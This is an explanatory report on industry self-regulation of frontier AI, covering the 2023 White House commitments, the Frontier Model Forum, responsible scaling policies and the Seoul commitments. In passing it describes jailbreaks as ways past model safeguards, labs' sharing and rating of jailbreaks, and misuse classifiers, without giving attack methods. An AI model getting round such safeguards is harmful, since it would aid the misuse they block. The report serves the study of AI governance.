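# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI and its critics

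## What the self-regulation position holds and the arguments over it

Under industry self-regulation of frontier AI, the companies that build the most capable AI models write, apply and police their own safety rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Some of the rules are voluntary commitments, which are public promises, often to a government, that no law requires. Others are in safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies made such commitments to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to the White House again in September 2026. Each time,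 critics have doubted that the commitments could substitute for regulation.

Under ordinary law, a legislature sets the rules and a public body can punish companies that break them. In co-regulation, which lies between self-regulation and ordinary law, companies write the rules and a public body approves or enforces them. The usual American example is FINRA, a private, industry-funded body that regulates securities firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The balance between public and private authority can change over time. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Congress expanded the SEC's authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies in 1975, after gaps in their performance had become clear. Several AI proposals described as self-regulation are actually proposals for co-regulation.

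### A lasting arrangement or a stopgap

Among defenders who want self-regulation to last, the law professor Aram Gavoor is the most thorough. His *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier labs, and that the federal government can reinforce it by tying its purchases to benchmarks. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, supports his argument and calls self-regulation the approach most likely to produce sensible measures. But the essay also describes a digital authority that industry would design and Congress would then give enforcement powers. This would be co-regulation, and Gavoor also allows for later codification.

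The other version, held mainly by the labs, treats voluntary rules as a stopgap until laws take effect. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), by Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, collects early examples. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable AI efforts. That month Google's Sundar Pichai agreed to work with the European Union on voluntary standards for the period before its AI Act took effect.

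The requests have since become more detailed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and asks Congress for yearly independent audits, incident reporting and enforceable consequences. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares three lab chiefs' proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency that can block a release, modelled on the aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, with voluntary reviews that could become requirements for market access. Altman wants an international forum like the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog.

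The labs that write voluntary frameworks also ask for legislation, but on certain terms. OpenAI wants the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to approve or block them. It also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Few people defend pure self-regulation as a permanent arrangement. They mostly disagree about how far to rely on it while there is no law, and how much the law should leave to it.

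### The case for letting companies write the rules

Defenders of self-regulation usually begin by arguing that the people who train a frontier model see what it can do before anyone else. Existing government institutions, according to a Cato Institute commentary, are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks. But OpenAI itself lists things that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear attack. A lab that tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon needs some of that expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. Defenders can reply that joint testing fills the gap, and labs already work with CAISI on tests before release. That reply supports giving companies a large part in writing the rules much more than it supports letting them decide whether they have kept them. Hadfield and Clark (2026) separate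 these two jobs in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would set the priorities and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy.

Gavoor puts the most weight on speed. Legislatures move slowly and technical definitions expire, so a statute goes out of date faster than the technology it governs, whereas a lab can rewrite its framework in weeks. But the lab can weaken its framework just as quickly, without a vote or public hearing, and it has the most reason to do so when a rule becomes burdensome. Public rules also need not be slow. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), an interview by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, Wheeler argued for a more agile style of regulation, probably under a new agency, since the current ones lack the culture, structure and personnel for it. Defenders of self-regulation answer, correctly, that no such agency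 exists and that building one takes time. The speed argument therefore supports self-regulation much better as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement.

Voluntary rules also let companies try out practices that law can later adopt, as has happened to some extent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind. Critics object that a law modelled on industry practice repeats the industry's oversights and suits the companies that shaped it. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports a worry about regulatory capture, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers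 and security teams for a heavy certification process and startups do not. Legislators can require more than current practice. Wheeler and Levin (2024), in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, want a supervised process for developing standards, continuing oversight of compliance, and a market that rewards firms for exceeding the standards.

Defenders of self-regulation also hope that good conduct will spread from one company to another. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. However, companies may copy a policy document without the effort behind it. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told the same reporters that until companies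 settle and publish the measures, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". A defender can reply that even a copied document gives outsiders a text to hold the company to, but outsiders also need a way to see whether the company follows it.

The last argument is about the harm early regulation could do. RAND researchers warn that overly stringent security requirements could limit innovation, raise barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness, and the Trump administration has long favoured light regulation to keep the United States ahead of China. Amodei writes that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast progress would give up relatively little strategic advantage. The argument also has a logical problem. If the harm is lost time, sincere self-regulation does as much harm as law, because a month of extra testing takes a month either way.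 A defender's best answer is that a lab can drop a pledge when a Chinese rival surges but would still be bound by a statute, though critics object to pledges because labs can drop them so easily.

### The case against

Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* calls a promise without a penalty a "handshake agreement". Penalties are missing partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the central limit on private governance. Defenders reply that customers can punish a company by leaving, and the government can do so by buying elsewhere. US courts also judge negligence by what reasonable practice requires, so a published standard may count against a company that ignored it. However, a company may also cite the standard after an accident as proof of ordinary care,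 and in either case the court acts only after the harm has happened. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them.

A lab that polices itself also has a conflict of interest, because its own staff judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the company loses revenue if they say yes. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI, which had tried to address this problem with an unusual structure. They had hoped the structure could be a blueprint for responsible development, and they left after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an essay for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure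 of profit incentives". They write about only one company and were parties to the dispute, but few people have seen such an arrangement so closely.

The obvious remedy is to bring in outside evaluators, but their independence depends on who picks and pays them. Defenders of self-regulation can add that public regulators have conflicts of interest too. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts how the American mortgage company Fannie Mae found jobs for friends and relatives of elected officials and persuaded the executive branch to have critical reports rewritten. Still, an American regulatory commission has to hold public hearings and answer to the courts, unlike a company's internal safety committee.

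Competition makes both problems worse, and a small example shows how. Two labs are each about to release a model. Each can be careful, which means spending 1 unit on extra testing and releasing later, or fast. The market is worth 12 units. The labs split it evenly if they make the same choice, but a fast lab facing a careful one takes 10 and leaves 2. Each fast release also carries a risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, at an expected cost of 3 units to each lab. The numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is Lab A's payoff:

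| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| **Lab A fast** | 7, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between rushing a release and taking care. If B takes care, A gets 7 by rushing and 5 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 0 by rushing and loses 2 by taking care. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so they both rush and get 0 when they could each have had 5. A pledge to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine of more than 2 for rushing would make taking care the better choice whatever the rival does.

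Defenders reply that labs face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Rushing then earns 7 once and nothing afterwards, while staying careful earns 5 in every round. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff today, staying careful is worth 5/(1 − *d*) in total. This exceeds 7 whenever *d* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, which is not a demanding condition. But the argument also requires that each lab can see whether the other was careful, and that neither believes a single release could settle the race.

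Either of two other changes would make the pledge hold without a fine. If the shared cost of each fast release rose above 5, a lab would do better by being careful. If speed won no customers, so that the labs always split the market evenly, a shared cost above 1 would be enough.

Critics also charge that companies use pledges to delay law, which defenders partly concede. Gavoor writes, in a passage City Journal quotes with approval, that companies govern themselves voluntarily "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". The labs can point to their requests for legislation since 2023, but general requests are easy to make, and a company's response to a particular bill is better evidence. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, which is sympathetic to self-regulation, reports that industry opposed California's SB 1047, which would have created a state division to set and enforce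 standards for AI developers, and that the bill changed dramatically afterwards.

### Two older industries

The chemical industry offers the best-measured test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution levels. Firms assessed their own compliance, outside checks were not required, and the association had expelled no member for falling short.

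King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the federal government, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and sector. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the main models, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company or the association could have pointed to real progress and credited the programme with it.

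In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King reported that the industry later added third-party verification and a system for disciplining firms, and that his newer research suggested a positive effect. He is describing the influence of his own work, but the order of events fits the theory that self-regulation had needed sanctions and outside checks to work.

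Nuclear power is the defenders' best case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged the result a surprising success of self-regulation. His title comes from a utility chief who told his peers that each licensee was a hostage of every other because one more accident could close them all. Taylor and Wolak draw on Rees to describe how INPO worked. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives and showed them a ranking of their plants by name, a method one executive called "management by embarrassment". When the owner of the Peach Bottom plant resisted repeated findings, INPO convened an industry panel whose harsh criticism led the board to retire the company's top managers.

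INPO's written reports were guarded while the whole industry could read them. They became franker, according to James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, only when INPO restricted them to the plant's owner. The public could not check them. Taylor and Wolak cite fewer unplanned outages after 1979 and no major American accident, but they also credit mergers, new pricing rules and a changed federal regulator. The Project on Government Oversight (1999), a watchdog group, found that safety problems had been left to worsen. It blamed both the industry, which it considered unfit to regulate itself, and the regulator, which it said the industry had captured.

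INPO also always had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Plants also had a financial reason to belong to INPO. Under the federal law on nuclear liability, they in effect insure one another, and the commentator Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

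Frontier AI shares one important condition with nuclear power, the small number of companies (METR's twelve, against INPO's 26 members), but lacks most of the others. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) explained why other industries struggle to copy the nuclear model. The utilities had been through a single transforming crisis, competed little because each served its own region, ran essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods, which puts them close to the two-lab example with its original numbers.

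The hostage logic is also weaker for AI. Taylor and Wolak observe that it worked for nuclear power because electricity has other sources, so a government could plausibly close every reactor. They note that banks did not have the same fear of being shut down, because people thought finance was essential. A government that regards AI as essential to its contest with China is likely to treat the labs more like banks.

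King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made plants report their emissions, and nobody yet has a comparable measure of how safe a frontier model is. The threat of government intervention behind self-regulation does exist in a rough form for AI. The Next Web reports that within five weeks in the summer of 2026 the US government twice restricted or delayed frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, over fears about cyberattacks. But these interventions applied to particular releases, whereas a nuclear plant needs a federal licence to run at all.

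## The 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), by the law firm Akin, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), scored all sixteen companies on how fully they had kept their commitments and is the most detailed check so far.

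### What the companies promised

In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them do harm or fail, with outside experts as well as their own staff;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for this;
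3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever copies them has the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
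8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. The companies agreed to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. An auditor could verify both. Under the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to protecting children, among other things, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do that.

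The promises were also narrow in scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. No model then on the market qualified, and a company behind the leaders could keep releasing new ones without triggering these commitments. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the test to any model more powerful than the company's own best. A model released in early 2024 that beat its developer's previous ones but was weaker than GPT-4 would therefore be covered under the September clause but not the July one. Both clauses left out any new model weaker than the company's flagship, even if millions of people used it.

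The September text was looser in other ways. Companies would test for dangers such as help with weapons "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information only in ways consistent with their contracts and privacy law. The testing condition is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it lets each company decide what is relevant.

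In both texts the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The White House described them in July as a first step towards binding obligations, which fits the view of self-regulation as a stopgap. Nobody specified who decides when a law covers enough of the same issues, and California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now cover some of them. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues note, did not undo the commitments.

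### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

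OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The overall mean is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on which version's abstract one reads. The table of individual scores, in which the companies earn 256 of 480 points, gives 53.3%. It breaks down by commitment as follows:

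| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The commitment on model weights, for example, was scored on three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI earned two points because it had described secure research environments and a service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. Anthropic also earned two, for publishing its security measures and mentioning an insider-risk programme. Its policy discussed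 access controls but did not tie them specifically to the weights. Microsoft earned two points, and Google and Amazon earned one each.

Those eight points out of a possible 48 give the 17% average reported in the abstracts, with eleven companies at zero. The table lists 23% because it gives Palantir all three points by default, since Palantir is not, to the researchers' knowledge, a frontier developer. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so 17% is a better guide than 23%.

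The same kind of default inflates the watermarking score much more, because companies whose main models produce no audio or images received full marks. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall mean would fall from 53% to 47%.

### What the scores can and cannot show

Salesforce scored zero for internal red-teaming, despite reporting 19 exercises, because it did not make clear which risks they covered. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have kept the promise in private, and most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything. Companies also have an obvious reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

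That defence is weaker for public reports, where the study comes closest to showing that companies broke their promises. The companies had promised to publish reports containing their safety evaluations and describing their red-teaming procedures. Only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the zeros are debatable, though. Nvidia scored zero because its published safety results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the pledge required results on dangerous capabilities only where publishing them was responsible.

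The points companies earned can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, and all of them had signed, so unlike King and Lenox, they could not compare signers with non-signers or track changes over time. They recommend that future pledges include accountability measures, such as a public report after six months, partly so that outsiders can see what companies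 did differently.

Journalists had checked the companies' progress earlier. On the pledge's first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found shortfalls. But several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation, and had let policymakers see prototypes of policies in action.

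The White House never set up a way to monitor the pledge, and nobody seems to have repeated the full scoring since. Newer scorecards measure other things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, grades the labs' current safety practices and concludes that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Wang and colleagues present Anthropic's web page, which matches its commitments with its actions, as a model for other companies, although the page is self-reported.

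### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept one part of the second commitment on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement, when they introduced the Frontier Model Forum. They had presumably been planning it before they signed, so the pledge may have described a project already under way. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that it still had those six members.

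The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and others share information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. It does not lobby, but it sends comments to government agencies.

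Members pay for the Forum and supply its board. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member in the second year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each of the six board members works for a different member company, several in policy or public affairs. The founders originally said in *Our purpose* that they would set up an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds, but the annual report lists no such board.

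A larger sum went through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund supported by the four founding companies and several philanthropies. It granted $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Outside researchers and regulators can also use the test to check a lab's claims, which makes it one of the Forum's more useful products.

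Members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025, twenty months after the Forum began. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The flaws include jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged such material, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. It gave neither the number of exchanges nor an example of a flaw that a company had fixed as a result.

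Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of whether the exchange works. Governments are not yet part of the exchange, although the 2023 pledge also covered sharing with them. The Forum says it will build channels to governments as needed, and plans to start with a trial that includes other frontier AI companies.

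The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists four technical reports and four shorter issue briefs for 2025, and one technical report and six briefs for January to July 2026. Most of the technical reports explain how to carry out parts of a safety framework, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or using outside assessors. The latest, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), notes that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

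Later in 2026 the Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a method for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If different labs arrive at similar ratings, they can fix the worst problems first and compare their results. The Forum is still testing whether labs' ratings agree, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

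None of this gives the Forum power over its members. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page required applicants to publish guidelines for managing risk, to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and to commit to three years of funding. It set no penalty for a member that later fell short. Any discipline would have to come from a board of the members' own employees. The Forum's three tasks do not include inspecting members, whereas the nuclear industry's institute inspected its members from the start. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that three of the Forum's members were planning a separate body modeled on FINRA, so they may not expect the Forum to take on that role.

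### Did membership raise the scores?

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. A small part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. Without those two indicators, the six members still lead, averaging 73% against 42%.

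Company size does not explain the scores well. Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, though both were among the most valuable companies in the world at the end of 2024, while Anthropic was far smaller and scored 80%. Signing early does not explain much either. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the average for the September group.

Selection is a more likely cause. The Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models and that already publish guidelines on their risks, and several of the indicators reward the same kind of publication. These conditions favour companies that would have scored well anyway, the reverse of the pattern in Responsible Care. Membership may still have helped, since the Forum's working groups and reports give companies practices to copy. Testing this would require scores for the same companies before and after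 they joined, and none exist for the years before the pledge.

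## Responsible scaling policies and the 2024 Seoul commitments

Under the White House pledge, companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Anthropic tried to specify its response in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have stated safeguards in place or stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one.

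### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic borrowed the design from biology laboratories, which work under stricter rules the more dangerous their germs are. It called its own sets of rules AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2, more dangerous ones would need ASL-3, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above for later. Moving up a level involved four steps:

1. **Capability threshold.** Anthropic names a dangerous ability. One example, in the wording of later versions, is significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make and use biological weapons.
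2. **Test.** Staff test for that ability each time the model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold, and at least every three months.
3. **Required safeguards.** A model that reaches the threshold needs the next level's protections against misuse and against theft of its weights.
4. **Pause.** If those protections are not ready, Anthropic stops training more powerful models, delays release, or both.

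The tests also had to leave a margin large enough that a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested would still be below the threshold. If a model passed at 1 unit of compute, Anthropic would test again at 4 units, and the threshold was not expected to be reached before 6.

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures, which made the policy stricter than an ordinary testing programme. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

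### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first moved up a level, to ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3. But its policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer show that for Opus 4 on chemical and biological weapons.

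To prevent misuse, Anthropic's new protections included classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic strengthened its security against sophisticated non-state attackers. Plans it had published in October 2024 included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

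Anthropic did not need to pause because the safeguards were ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them for later models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. This is good evidence that a threshold can make a company build protections early, but not that Anthropic would have paused, since it later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

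### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. A revision in April 2025 kept only two levels. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

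Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, pairs "critical capability levels" with security and deployment measures. Google described the first version as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

Google warned in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had included a similar exception in a footnote to its October 2024 version. All three labs had therefore made their if-then commitments conditional on rivals' behaviour before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

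### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to twenty. With Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French developers, the group was much more international than the one that signed the White House commitments.

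Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

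Compliance with the Seoul commitments can mean that a company published a framework, that it followed the framework, or that it did not loosen the framework before a difficult rule could apply. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and outsiders can easily check only the first.

In March 2025, METR counted twelve signatories with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had published theirs in 2023 or 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so in February 2025, close to the deadline. Nvidia was also on the list. xAI was a partial case because it had only a draft at the Paris summit, which it promised to finish within three months. It missed that date and published a revised framework on 20 August 2025.

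The other eight signatories (40%) were not on METR's list: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's total had not risen by December 2025. Missing the deadline had no formal consequence.

### Did companies follow their frameworks?

Anthropic's own disclosures are some of the best evidence on its conduct. After the policy's first year, the company listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed a set of test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

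Anthropic judged that these lapses had added little risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. The weak tests matter more, since a model that seems safe only because it was poorly tested would never trigger the safeguards. Anthropic also changed the requirements it had failed to meet, extending the three-month interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin, which it said the science could not yet support. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that can change a rule after breaking it will usually appear compliant the following year.

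A later lapse was more serious, if the account is right. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the main ASL-3 defence against misuse, for eleven months. Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic reported it.

The best-known dispute concerns Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google defended the delay by pointing to the model's experimental status. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google published a fuller one on 28 April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its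 Seoul commitments. Google told *TIME* that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing safety results, so Google has a reasonable defence on the wording. Its argument that the model was experimental is weaker, because the public could already use it and the label would not have lessened any harm it caused. Still, a late report does not show that Google skipped the tests or released a model above its thresholds. The complaint was about transparency, and outsiders had too little information to judge whether Google had done either of those things.

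### Rules that changed before they applied

In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, so that it would not be designing the next set of rules under pressure to release. On 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4, it recorded that it would no longer commit to defining each level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

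On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is fair for biological weapons, but the timing invites suspicion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its rules just as they began to matter.

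The largest change came in late February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic (2026) said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

### What version 3.0 did to the pause

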